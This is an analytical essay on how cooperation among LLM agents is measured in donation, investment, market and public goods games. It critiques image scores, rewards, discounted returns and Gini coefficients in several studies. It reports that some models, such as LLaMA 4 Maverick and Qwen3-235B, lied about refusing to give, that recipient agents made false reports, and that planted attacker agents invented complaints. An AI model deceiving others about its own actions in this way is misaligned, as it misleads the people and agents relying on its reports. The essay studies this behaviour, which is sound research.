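The image score in the ALIGN results counts what agents did, but the other agents know only what recipients wrote, which was sometimes false. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, Jack refuses to give to Luke, and Luke, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, publicly praises him for cooperating. In another, with Qwen3-235B, Jack gives to Kate, but she announces that he defected and advises everyone to withhold help from him. Jack's image score rises by one point for the gift, while Kate's false report damages his reputation.

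Even truthful reports differ in how they affect a donor's reputation. When donors refused, recipients running on reasoning models mostly criticised them, while recipients running on chat models mostly posted neutral comments. Two agents with identical image scores can therefore have different reputations, depending on which model their group runs on. Several models cooperated less when Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with binary signals, which also suggests that the wording matters.

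Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lying by adding two attackers who always defect, praise each other and invent complaints about the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The mutual praise may have had little effect. If the game's usual rules applied, two agents meet only once and only the recipient writes, so the pair had one chance to praise. The false complaints were probably the harder test.

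Even without gossip, agents could have learned something about each other's true records, so these runs were slightly less private than the theory assumes. Donors see their recipient's current holdings, and the rules state how much everyone started with. Since nobody makes more than four gifts, a recipient who is 7 units up must have received two gifts (+10) and made three (−3). One who is 10 units up must have received two and made none, but the donor can't tell whether that recipient refused to give, because the donor can't be sure how many turns the recipient has had. The published examples of the agents' reasoning contain nothing like this calculation.

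### Donors who report on themselves

In another extension, the donor publicly states what it did, alongside the recipient's report. Zhu and colleagues measured honesty as the share of rounds in which the donor's statement was true. They conclude that strong reasoning models cooperate often and are usually honest, while weaker models defect and then claim to have cooperated.

The honesty score has a weakness, which is that donors who gave have nothing to hide. If a model gives with probability p, then

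honesty = p × (share of gifts reported truthfully) + (1 − p) × (share of refusals admitted).

If a model always says "I cooperated", its honesty score equals its cooperation ratio. LLaMA 4 Maverick scored 0.15 on both, with a standard error of 0.07 for each, as we would expect if the two scores matched in every run. Other mixtures of true and false statements could produce the same averages, but the simplest explanation is that the model always claimed to have cooperated.

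If a model reported all of its gifts truthfully, the formula gives the share of refusals that it admitted:

| Model | Cooperation ratio | Honesty | Refusals admitted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 1.00 | 1.00 | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 0.94 | 0.97 | about half |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.92 | 0.91 | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.73 | 0.88 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.71 | 0.90 | 66% |
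| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.49 | 35% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.15 | 0.15 | none |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.36 | 36% |

The ranking changes a good deal. GPT-4o Mini's honesty score of 0.91 is slightly below its cooperation ratio, so it must have misreported at least one gift. It may not have admitted any of its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has about the same honesty score but seems to have admitted most of its refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on never refused, so we can't tell from its perfect score whether it would admit a refusal. The estimate for o4-mini is based on only about ten refusals.

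Lying didn't benefit the models that lied most. In the first round, one Qwen agent reasoned that Kate would report its refusal truthfully, but decided to refuse and lie about it anyway because later agents might not know which report to believe. Qwen's agents all refused every time and earned nothing. LLaMA 4 Maverick's cooperation ratio was 0.94 with ordinary gossip and 0.15 when donors could give their own account. It's hard to say how much of that fall came from the lying itself, because the prompts also changed and donors may be more willing to refuse if they expect to talk their way out of it.

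### Letting each agent keep its own scores

A different approach is to score each agent's reputation directly. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called RepuNet. Each agent stores an entry for every other agent it has met or heard gossip about. The entry records the other agent's identity and role, the scenario, a short description in words (one example calls an agent too self-centred) and a number from −1 to 1. Agents also keep an entry about themselves, which is meant to reflect how others see them.

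The language model produces the number itself, without a formula. After each meeting or piece of gossip, the system shows the model its previous entry and the new information and prompts it for an updated one. The model can take into account motives, excuses and context, which a count of gifts and refusals can't, and it could in principle treat a justified refusal as justified without a programmed rule.

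The drawback is that the scores are hard to compare. A group of nine agents has up to 9 × 8 = 72 scores of others and nine of self, whereas image scoring has nine in total. One agent's 0.4 may not mean the same as another's, and a second researcher can't recompute either from the log of gifts. Researchers can check the scores against the log by testing whether agents that gave more received higher scores from others, but that requires computing something like an image score first.

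In three scenarios, including a prisoner's dilemma and an investment game, Ren and colleagues find that cooperation collapses without RepuNet and survives with it. They also find that, unlike people, the agents prefer to pass on good news about others. The cooperation results don't isolate the effect of the reputation scores, because RepuNet agents can also cut ties with partners they distrust. When they removed any one component of the system, cooperation fell.

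## The case for scoring what agents earn: reward per round

Giving in the donation game is worthwhile because the recipient gains more than the donor loses. If the recipient gained less than the donor lost, every gift would make the group poorer but still raise the cooperation ratio and the image score. Reward per round measures the benefits of cooperation directly, so anyone who values cooperation for those benefits has a good reason to use it.

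Earnings also account for what agents waste by punishing each other, which a count of gifts leaves out. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran a version of the game in which a donor could punish a recipient by spending x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's, so the group lost 3x in total. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14% of their encounters and ended up much poorer than in the version without punishment.

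Agents can also waste resources by being too restrained. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had groups of agents fish from a shared lake. Each agent eats a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings run out. When fish grew back quickly, groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, sometimes fished so little that members starved, even though these groups would have scored high on a count of restrained acts.

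Finally, researchers can score payoffs without deciding which moves count as cooperative. This helps in games where that is hard to decide, like the pricing game in *CoopEval*.

### Earnings per what?

In the ALIGN experiment, each agent earns 16 units under full cooperation, which is 2.00 per interaction it takes part in, 0.44 per game round and 4.00 per decision as donor.

An agent's earnings per game round depend on group size. If each pair of n agents meets once, there are n(n − 1)/2 game rounds, but each agent takes part in only n − 1 of them. Its earnings per game round are therefore 2/n times its earnings per own interaction. Doubling the group from 9 to 18 would halve the fully cooperative score from 0.44 to 0.22, even though every agent behaved as before. Dividing by an agent's own interactions is therefore better for comparing groups of different sizes.

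Even with that denominator, comparing scores across games can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues also ran a two-way version with the same b and c, in which both players in a meeting choose at once whether to give. It had five agents, and each had four meetings. Full cooperation again earns each agent 16 units, but in half as many interactions, so the top score is 4.00. When agents could gossip and no end was announced, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on cooperated every time in both games, yet it scored 4.00 in the two-way game and 2.00 in the other.

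Knowing the denominator also helps to catch mistakes. In the one-way game, each gift adds 4 units and each meeting involves two agents, so the group's mean reward per interaction an agent takes part in must be twice the cooperation ratio. For GPT-4o Mini without gossip and with an announced end, the published ratio is 0.23, so the reward should be about 0.46, but the published reward is 0.90. The same row appears in the results for the two-way game, where the reward should be four times the ratio, or 0.92. The row in the donation-game table is therefore probably a copying error.

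### Earnings out of how much?

Raw payoffs aren't comparable across values of b and c. With b = 5 and c = 1, full cooperation earns 2 per own interaction, and with b = 2 and c = 1 it earns 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore perfect in the second game and a quarter of the maximum in the first. The usual remedy is to place the mean payoff on a scale from no cooperation to full cooperation:

normalised payoff = (actual − payoff if nobody cooperates) / (payoff if everybody cooperates − payoff if nobody cooperates).

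In the donation game, the group's mean reward per round gives the same information as the cooperation ratio. Reward per round is more informative in games where agents can gain or lose in several ways.

Gupta and colleagues' efficiency score divides each round's total catch by the largest catch that the lake can replace, then averages over rounds. A value above 1 in any round means overfishing. The flaw in this score is that agents can raise it by depleting the stock. In their model, the largest sustainable catch is a quarter of the growth rate times the lake's capacity, which is 5% of capacity at their low growth rate of 0.2. If a group could empty a full lake in the first round, it would catch 20 times that amount. Its efficiency would be 0.4 if averaged over the 50 rounds that a run can last, and 20 if averaged over only the one round in which there were fish. Gupta and colleagues also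 report how long each group lasts, which would show that this group ran out of fish after one round.

### The group's mean and one agent's earnings

A gift adds b − c to the group's total no matter who gives or receives it. The group's mean payoff is therefore a reasonable measure of welfare, but it can't show exploitation, because one agent's loss to another cancels out in the mean. Detecting exploitation requires individual earnings or a measure of their spread, such as the Gini coefficient.

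Ranking agents by individual earnings can put a free rider on top, because an agent that never gives while everyone else does earns more than it would under full cooperation. So unlike a high group mean, which is a good sign about the group, a high individual payoff may only show that the agent had generous partners.

Vallinder and Hughes use both figures. They compare models by the group's average, but within each group they let the richest agents survive.

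### When wealth compounds

The game starts with 12 agents running on the same model, each holding 10 units. Before play, each agent writes itself a strategy. In each of 12 rounds, the agents meet in pairs. The donor gives up any amount it chooses, and the recipient receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles. The donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away the last time it was a donor. It also sees what the agent who received that donation had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The agents don't know how many rounds there will be.

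After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own before the next generation plays. This continues for ten generations. Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage, so Vallinder and Hughes run each generation's game twice, making every agent a last-round recipient once, and select survivors by their average wealth across the two runs.

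They also say that no two agents meet twice, but this can't be right as described. If roles strictly alternate, an agent can meet only the six agents on the opposite schedule, so 12 rounds must include repeats. The repeats matter less because the prompts contain no record of an agent's earlier meetings.

The score is the average holding after the last round. Recipients can pass on what they receive, so early gifts multiply, whereas in the ALIGN donation game a gift is worth the same 4 units whenever it happens. The average reaches its maximum if everyone always gives everything. It then rises from 10 to 15 in the first round and doubles 11 times, to 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720. No agent holds that amount, because half end with 61,440 each and the other half with nothing.

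The next table shows what happens if every donor always gives the same share of its holdings. The figures follow from the rules and aren't experimental results.

| Share given each time | Average final resources | Percentage of maximum | Average growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 20% | 37 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 50% | 394 | 1.3% | 36% |
| 60% | 931 | 3.0% | 46% |
| 80% | 5,413 | 18% | 69% |
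| 100% | 30,720 | 100% | 95% |

Giving half earns barely 1% of the maximum, and going from 50% to 60% more than doubles earnings. Dividing by the maximum doesn't make the curve any less steep. Growth per round is a much closer measure of how much the agents give.

Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in a short conference version of *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, chart five runs per model on scales that reach 6,000 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 600 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4o. The tops of the Claude and GPT-4o charts differ by a factor of 150, which corresponds to growth of about 70% per round for Claude and 12% for GPT-4o. That gap is still large, but it looks more like the difference between giving 80% and giving 20% than a 150-fold difference in cooperativeness. Even the top of the Claude chart is only about a fifth of the maximum.

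Only Claude's average improved over the generations. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, so their successors may rank differently.

Runs of the same model also differed a lot. Claude's groups built up cooperation in three of five runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold in initial generosity, since first-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the two failed runs and 50%, 53% and 54% in the others. This is suggestive, but the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten even if initial generosity were irrelevant. Because rewards compound, an average over five runs mostly reflects the most successful ones, so it helps to look at each run or at the median.

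I am similarly cautious about the punishment results for Claude. Its average resources rose when punishment was available, but its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or a handful of times across all five runs. The possibility of punishment may have changed how agents played, or the five runs may have gone better by chance.

Vallinder and Hughes repeated the experiment with gifts multiplied by 1.5 and by 3 instead of 2, and the trends for each model stayed much the same. But raw scores cannot be compared across multipliers, because the highest possible average is about 1,081 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3. A final average of 6,000 would be impossible in the first case and under 0.2% of the maximum in the second.

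### Similar investments, different returns

Wealth also compounds in the investment game that Zhu and colleagues ran. An investor gives any part of its resources to a responder, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to send back. An investment of I units always adds 2I to the pair's total, and the amount returned determines only how they split it.

With gossip, two of the chat models invested similar shares of their resources but had very different returns:

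| Model | Share invested | Share returned | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 17.18 ± 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.42 ± 0.18 | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 32.74 ± 23.48 |

GPT-4o Mini looks more cooperative on both shares, but DeepSeek earned almost twice as much. One possible reason is that average shares don't reflect how wealthy each investor was.

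But the standard error of 23.48 suggests that DeepSeek's higher mean may simply reflect variation between runs. One run with a return of about 127 and four with about 9 would produce the same mean and standard error, and in that case GPT-4o Mini would have done better in a typical run. The individual results may have looked different, but some runs must have gone far better than others, and the gap of about 15.6 between the two models is smaller than the standard error. This variation also weakens the comparison with DeepSeek's own runs without gossip, which returned 7.34 on average. Gossip may have helped a great deal, but these five runs aren't enough to establish that it did.

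### Whose earnings?

In the donation game, agents take turns in both roles, so a policy that helps recipients eventually helps everyone. Buyers and sellers in a market don't swap places. Zhu and colleagues tested one with six of each, in which buyers could publish reviews of sellers. Sellers choose between high and low quality, and buyers choose between a customised product, a standardised one and nothing. If they trade, the payoffs are:

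| Quality and product | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, customised | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| High, standardised | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low, customised | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Low, standardised | 1 | 1 | 2 |

High quality always costs the seller 1 unit. If the buyer chooses the standardised product, high quality just moves that unit from seller to buyer, leaving the total unchanged. It increases the total only when the buyer chooses the customised product.

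The table below gives average rewards and shares without gossip, followed by the same figures with gossip.

| Model | Sellers' reward | Buyers' reward | High-quality production | Customised purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1.05 → 0.76 | 1.17 → 2.33 | 0.26 → 0.99 | 0.15 → 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 1.06 → 1.91 | 1.06 → 2.93 | 0.11 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.95 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.06 → 0.87 | 0.97 → 1.13 | 0.00 → 0.13 | 0.03 → 0.00 |

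If we counted only sellers' good behaviour, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek would tie at 0.99. But their sellers earned very different amounts, because a seller who always supplies high quality earns 2 units on each customised sale and 0 on each standardised one. With 38% of purchases customised, that averages 0.76, Kimi-K2's published figure. More than half of purchases must be customised for these sellers to earn more than the 1 unit they would get by selling low-quality standardised goods. Kimi-K2's buyers were too cautious for that, and they also earned less themselves, since the customised product would have given them 3 units instead of 2.

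Buyers' average reward rose with gossip for all eight models, while sellers' fell for four of them. Whether gossip improved the market for those four depends on whose earnings we count. For Kimi-K2, one of the four, the average reward across buyers and sellers rose from 1.11 to about 1.55, or from 44% to 62% of the 2.5 units that each agent could earn on average. If we instead set the zero point at the reward from low-quality standardised trade, which selfish agents would settle on in a single round, the rise is from 7% to 36%. Both percentages treat a unit gained by a buyer as making up for a unit lost by a seller, which the owner of a selling agent might not accept. With only five runs, though, the fall in Kimi-K2's sellers' reward is about one standard error and could be due to chance.

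## The case for scoring what agents are told to maximise: discounted return

The ALIGN prompt instructs each donor to maximise its discounted reward and states the value of γ. It doesn't instruct donors to seek a high cooperation ratio, a good image score or high average earnings, so discounted return is the only one of the four scores that measures how well agents do their assigned task.

The other scores can penalise an agent for following its instructions. At γ = 0.1, for example, giving doesn't raise an agent's discounted return, so an agent that refuses to give has followed its prompt, but its cooperation ratio and image score both fall. If it receives fewer gifts later because it refused, its reward per round falls too.

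The theory also uses discounted returns, so testing it requires measuring them. Geng and colleagues show that the same holds for agents that learn by trial and error. Their agents estimate, for each action in each situation, the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows, and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. A pattern of behaviour is stable under this kind of learning if the action it prescribes always has a strictly higher expected discounted return than the alternative.

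An agent with a low return may still have maximised well. If eight agents always refuse, the ninth can do no better than refuse too, and all nine end with 0. Each agent is told to seek the best expected return given what others will do, but the score adds up what it actually received.

### Two meanings of γ

The discount factor γ can describe an agent's impatience. An agent with γ = 0.99 values one unit of payoff at the next step as much as 0.99 units now, and a payoff loses about half its value over 69 steps. With γ = 0.5, it loses half its value in one step.

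The discount factor γ can also be the probability that the game continues after each interaction. The second interaction then takes place with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on, so an agent's expected total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the same sum as the discounted return. The average length of such a game is 1/(1 − γ) interactions, which is 100 at γ = 0.99, two at γ = 0.5 and 1.1 at γ = 0.1. If an agent is impatient and the game may also stop, γ is the agent's own discount factor multiplied by the probability of continuing.

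The ALIGN prompt fits the first reading because it says the rounds continue indefinitely and gives the discount factor separately. Under the second reading, nine in ten games at γ = 0.1 would stop after one interaction, and one in ten million would reach the eighth.

Experiments with people usually rely on the second reading, because experimenters can't assign people a level of patience but can control when a game stops. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys this work. Roth and Murnighan introduced the standard method in 1978. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that the players know. Each player earns the sum of their payoffs from all rounds.

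This matches discounting only if players are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average earnings and not how much those earnings vary. Sherstyuk and colleagues, whose experiment the survey describes, tested this assumption by paying some players for every round and others only for the last. If the game continues with probability δ, round n is the last with probability (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹. Expected pay under the last-round rule is therefore 1 − δ times the usual discounted sum. A risk-neutral player should behave the same way under both rules, and the two groups did behave similarly.

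Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that stop at random with games of a fixed length. People cooperated more when the end was uncertain, even when the expected number of rounds was the same.

People needed practice to respond strongly to the continuation probability, however. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 2,415 participants in two-player games and estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round for one set of payoffs. Raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 raised the estimated cooperation rate from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. The ALIGN agents play one game with no practice, although their models' training text may have included the theory.

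### Which steps count

Zhu and colleagues define an agent's return as the sum of γᵗ⁻¹ times its reward at step t, where t counts the game's rounds. Taken literally, this definition discounts an agent's later payoffs for every round that passes, including those it sits out. The equilibrium proofs instead discount by the number of the agent's own interactions. The published returns suggest which version the researchers used.

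Suppose everybody always gives, and let S = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶, the combined weight of an agent's first, third, fifth and seventh interactions. If only its own interactions count as steps, its return is

- (γb − c)S if it starts as donor
- (b − γc)S if it starts as recipient.

At γ = 0.99, S is 3.882, so the two kinds of agent have returns of 15.33 and 15.57. The average over five agents of the first kind and four of the second is 15.44, the published figure for full cooperation.

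If the 36 game rounds are the steps, the calculation is simpler. Every gift adds 4 units to the group's total, so the discounted total is 4(1 + γ + … + γ³⁵), or 121.4 units at γ = 0.99. That averages 13.49 units per agent across the nine agents.

There is a third possibility. The pseudocode for ALIGN pairs up all the agents at each step, which with nine agents would mean four meetings at once and one agent sitting out. Nine such steps would cover all 36 pairs. The table compares the average returns under full cooperation:

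| What counts as a step | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own interactions | 15.44 | 3.76 | 1.92 |
| Game rounds with one meeting each | 13.49 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Game rounds with four meetings each | 15.37 | 3.55 | 1.98 |
| Published return | 15.44 | 3.76 | 1.92 |

Only the first row matches the published figures at all three values of γ. The split of five and four also affects the result, as the opposite split would give 2.53 at γ = 0.1. In the two-way game, where both players choose at once, four interactions worth 4 units each come to 15.76 at γ = 0.99, which also matches the published figure.

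At γ = 0.1, o4-mini's average return was −0.03, which also suggests that the agents have separate clocks. A negative average is possible with separate clocks but not with a shared one, because a shared clock would give the donor's cost and the recipient's benefit the same weight, and every gift would then raise the group's total.

The clock is still inferred from the numbers, and it differs from the written definition. Applying that definition to the same log at γ = 0.5 would give less than a quarter of the published return.

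### Who goes first

At low values of γ, an agent's return depends heavily on its first role. The next table again assumes that everybody always gives. Its last column shows the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same return.

| γ | Return if first a donor | Return if first a recipient | Group mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15.33 | 15.57 | 15.44 | 0.00 |
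| 0.5 | 1.99 | 5.98 | 3.76 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | −0.51 | 4.95 | 1.92 | 0.70 |

At γ = 0.1, agents that start as donors and always give lose overall, even though everyone else gives too. They give up a full unit at once, and the four gifts they receive later are worth about half a unit in total. GPT-4o Mini's agents gave every time at this setting, so in each run five of the nine must have ended below the 0 they would have got if nobody had ever given. The mean of 1.92 is positive only because the other four gained.

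Zhu and colleagues calculate the Gini coefficient by adding up the absolute differences between the returns of all pairs of agents, counting each pair in both directions, and dividing by 2n times the sum of the returns, where n is the number of agents. At γ = 0.1, there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs with different starting roles. Each pair counts twice and differs by 5.45 units, so the numerator is 218.2. The returns sum to 17.27, so the denominator is 2 × 9 × 17.27 = 310.9, and the coefficient is 0.70. In general, full cooperation in this game gives

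Gini = 40(1 − γ) / (45 + 63γ).

The published coefficients for full cooperation, 0.00, 0.26 and 0.70, all match. The inequality comes only from the order in which agents gave and received. Every agent gave four times, received four times and finished 16 units up, so the 0.70 does not mean that a few free riders took most of the gains.

Running each game twice with the starting roles swapped would remove this effect from each agent's average. Vallinder and Hughes did this for a similar reason.

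### Early and late gifts

Timing can also separate the return from the cooperation ratio. At γ = 0.1, an agent's first interaction carries 90% of the total weight of all eight. What a gift adds to the group's total therefore depends mostly on whether either agent is playing for the first time:

| Donor's own interaction | Recipient's own interaction | Change in the group's discounted total |
|---|---|---|
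| First | First | +4.0 |
| Second | First | +4.9 |
| First | Second | −0.5 |
| Second | Second | +0.4 |
| Third | Third | +0.04 |

All five gifts count equally towards the cooperation ratio. Two groups with the same ratio can therefore have very different returns, as may have happened with DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking off and LLaMA 4 Maverick:

| Model, γ = 0.1 | Cooperation ratio | Discounted return |
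|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.27 ± 0.13 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.24 ± 0.19 | 0.50 ± 0.49 |

LLaMA's average return was ten times DeepSeek's, although its agents gave slightly less often. The gap of 0.45 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5, so the two models can't be ranked. LLaMA's standard error is nearly as large as its mean, which suggests that one run produced almost all of its return.

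DeepSeek's standard error is larger than its mean, which can't happen if every run has a return of zero or more. The group's discounted return must therefore have been negative in at least one run, because the agents gave away units early and received their benefits late.

At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents gave more often with thinking off than with thinking on (0.90 against 0.80) but had a lower average return (2.73 ± 0.82 against 3.19 ± 0.28). This difference could also be chance.

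In the main runs at γ = 0.99, timing hardly matters, so multiplying the cooperation ratio by 15.44 approximates the return. For Kimi-K2-Instruct with gossip and no announced end, this gives 11.27, and the published return is 11.21.

### When the Gini coefficient stops making sense

The published Gini coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at γ = 0.1 is −9.88, with a standard error of 10.36. For nine agents with no negative returns, the coefficient must lie between 0 and 8/9 (about 0.89). Here some returns are negative, so the sum in the denominator can be close to zero or negative.

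A single gift can produce such a value. Suppose a run contains only one gift, made by an agent in its first interaction to an agent in its second. The donor's return is −1, the recipient's is 0.5 and the other seven agents have 0. The total is −0.5 and the coefficient is −2.67. Now add one gift between two other agents, both in their second interaction. The total rises to −0.1, so the group is better off on this measure, but the coefficient falls to −17.3 because the denominator is closer to zero. One run like this can dominate the average of several ordinary ones.

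Values between 0 and 1 can also be unreliable. When donors could report on themselves, LLaMA 4 Maverick had an average coefficient of 0.94 at γ = 0.99, above the limit of 0.89, so some agents must have had negative returns. This can happen even when γ is high, because an agent that gives and never receives has a negative return at any γ.

The coefficient also doesn't distinguish a group that always gives from one that never does. If all returns are 0, the formula divides zero by zero, and the published tables show 0.00, the same as for full cooperation at γ = 0.99. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a coefficient of only 0.05 with gossip and no announced end, although its cooperation ratio varied widely between runs (0.69 ± 0.24). Both figures would result if nearly everyone gave in some runs and nearly nobody did in others.

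Reporting the standard deviation of returns would avoid the division. Another option is to calculate the Gini coefficient from undiscounted totals. Every gift then adds 4 units to the sum, so the coefficient can't be negative, and full cooperation gives 0 whatever the value of γ. The coefficient could still exceed 0.89 if some agents gave more than they got back.

### A future that the log leaves out

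The first objection to scoring the ALIGN agents by discounted return is that the "infinite" game stops after 36 rounds. The agents are told to weigh an endless future, but the score covers only eight interactions.

The score misses a share of the endless game's discounted value that depends on γ. If everyone keeps giving, the first eight interactions account for 1 − γ⁸ of that value. This is 99.6% at γ = 0.5 and practically everything at γ = 0.1, but only 7.7% at γ = 0.99. With the main runs' γ of 0.99, an agent that starts as donor would get about 198 units from the endless game, and the score includes 15.33 of them.

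The cut can also make a bad decision look good. The four agents that start as recipients have their last turn as donor in their eighth interaction. An agent that refuses then saves 0.93 discounted units, and the log ends before anyone can withhold help from it. Its score goes up, even though in the endless game it might have lost nearly all its future return by refusing.

The agents had no reason to exploit this cutoff, because the prompt specified no final round. All groups also faced the same cutoff, so comparing returns with and without gossip is still fair for the first eight interactions. But the comparison doesn't estimate how much better off the agents would be in the long run, because cooperation could collapse or recover later.

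Experiments with people have found ways round this problem, and Dal Bó and Fréchette describe several:

- Players complete a fixed number of rounds in which payoffs shrink at the discount rate, and random stopping begins only after that.
- After the fixed rounds, players finish with a different game whose payoffs stand in for the value of continuing.
- Players complete a whole block of rounds before learning whether the game had already stopped partway through, and they earn money only for the rounds before it stopped.

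Fréchette and Yuksel compared these designs with ordinary random stopping. People cooperated more under every design when the payoffs allowed cooperation in equilibrium, though the size of the difference varied.

The block design would be easy to use with language models, since the software could draw the stopping point after the run. At γ = 0.99, however, 92% of games would last longer than the eight interactions available. Because no pair may meet twice, giving every agent 100 interactions would take 101 agents and 5,050 meetings. Lowering γ to 0.7 would require fewer interactions, since eight would cover 94% of the discounted value. That γ would still be well above 0.2, where cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium.

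### Points that nobody receives

The other objection is that the model receives no reward. When an agent "earns" 5 units, the software changes a number in the next prompt, but the model's weights stay the same. By contrast, each reward changes how the learning agents that Geng and colleagues study act later.

How points turn into rewards matters even with people. Roth and Murnighan gave a prize to the best player instead of paying players in proportion to their points. Dal Bó and Fréchette mention this as one possible reason why cooperation levels in that experiment differed from those in later ones. A language model receives no prize for its points.

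A task score can still be valid if the agent receives no reward. We can grade a chess program by its wins without supposing that it enjoys winning. The discounted return likewise measures how well the agents did at the task in the prompt. If an agent trades on someone's behalf, that person receives the gains, so their patience should determine γ.

Some evidence also suggests that models use the γ they are given. Zhu and colleagues published explanations from DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on at three values of γ. At γ = 0.5, the model calculated that cooperating was worth about 2 and defecting about −0.333, and it cooperated. The value for cooperating comes from an endless stream of alternating costs and benefits, (0.5 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.25) = 2. The value for defecting assumes that the agent refuses once, keeps giving afterwards and never receives anything again, −0.25/(1 − 0.25) = −0.333. An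 agent that never gave again after refusing would do better, with a total of 0, but still worse than by cooperating. At γ = 0.1, the model concluded that the future loss from a bad reputation was smaller than the unit saved, and it defected.

These explanations show that the model could work with the objective it was given. They don't prove that the calculation caused the choice, and the main prompts encouraged equilibrium reasoning. They also don't measure how patient the model is by itself, because the experimenters supplied γ.

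## Whether a higher score is a better result

Zhu and colleagues don't always treat a higher score as better, although an agent told to maximise its return has presumably done better if its return is higher. In their tables, arrows beside the four scores show whether higher or lower is more desirable. All four point down, even beside reward per round and discounted return, wherever Zhu and colleagues expect selfish agents to defect: without gossip, with an announced end, or with γ = 0.1. They all point up in games with gossip, no announced end and a γ of 0.5 or 0.99.

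With gossip and no announced end, GPT-4o Mini's agents gave 99% of the time and had an average return of 15.23. With gossip and a known end, they gave 96% of the time and had an average return of 14.83. By the arrows, 15.23 is the second-best result of the eight models, and 14.83 is the worst.

The arrows combine two views of what a good agent is. On the welfare view, more giving and higher payoffs are better, because every gift creates 4 units that somebody keeps. On the incentive view, a good agent gives only when its incentives support giving, and an agent that gives without them makes a mistake that others could exploit.

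### Less giving from models that reason

Some results from 2025 look worrying on the welfare view. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with models that reason at length before they answer. One test was a public goods game for four players. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. A contributor gets back 50 of its own 100 points, and the other three players gain 50 each. The prompt describes these rules but doesn't tell the model to maximise anything.

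Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model. In their preprint of February 2025, cooperation was lower with reasoning in all four model families:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

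The developer matters at least as much as the reasoning. Claude with extended thinking cooperated far more often than DeepSeek-V3 did without any.

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 reasoning steps. In one published example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal that was not in the prompt.

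They then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These earnings are probably the cooperation rate in other units, not separate evidence that reasoning makes groups poorer. Each contribution turns 100 points into 200, so a group's 40 decisions can add at most 4,000 points to its total. The published earnings are 98% and 18.5% of that maximum, and o1's groups cooperated about 20% of the time. The earnings therefore seem to leave out the 4,000 points a group would have had if no one contributed. With those included, the GPT-4o groups end up with 67% more than the o1 groups, rather than five times as much.

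*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public goods game in which agents can also punish and reward each other. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent gets 20 tokens, joins a group with or without sanctions, and decides how much to contribute to that group's pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, each member can then spend up to 20 more tokens, each of which either adds 1 to another member's payoff or subtracts 3 from it. The prompts again set no goal. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes all 20 tokens, and 40 if nobody contributes.

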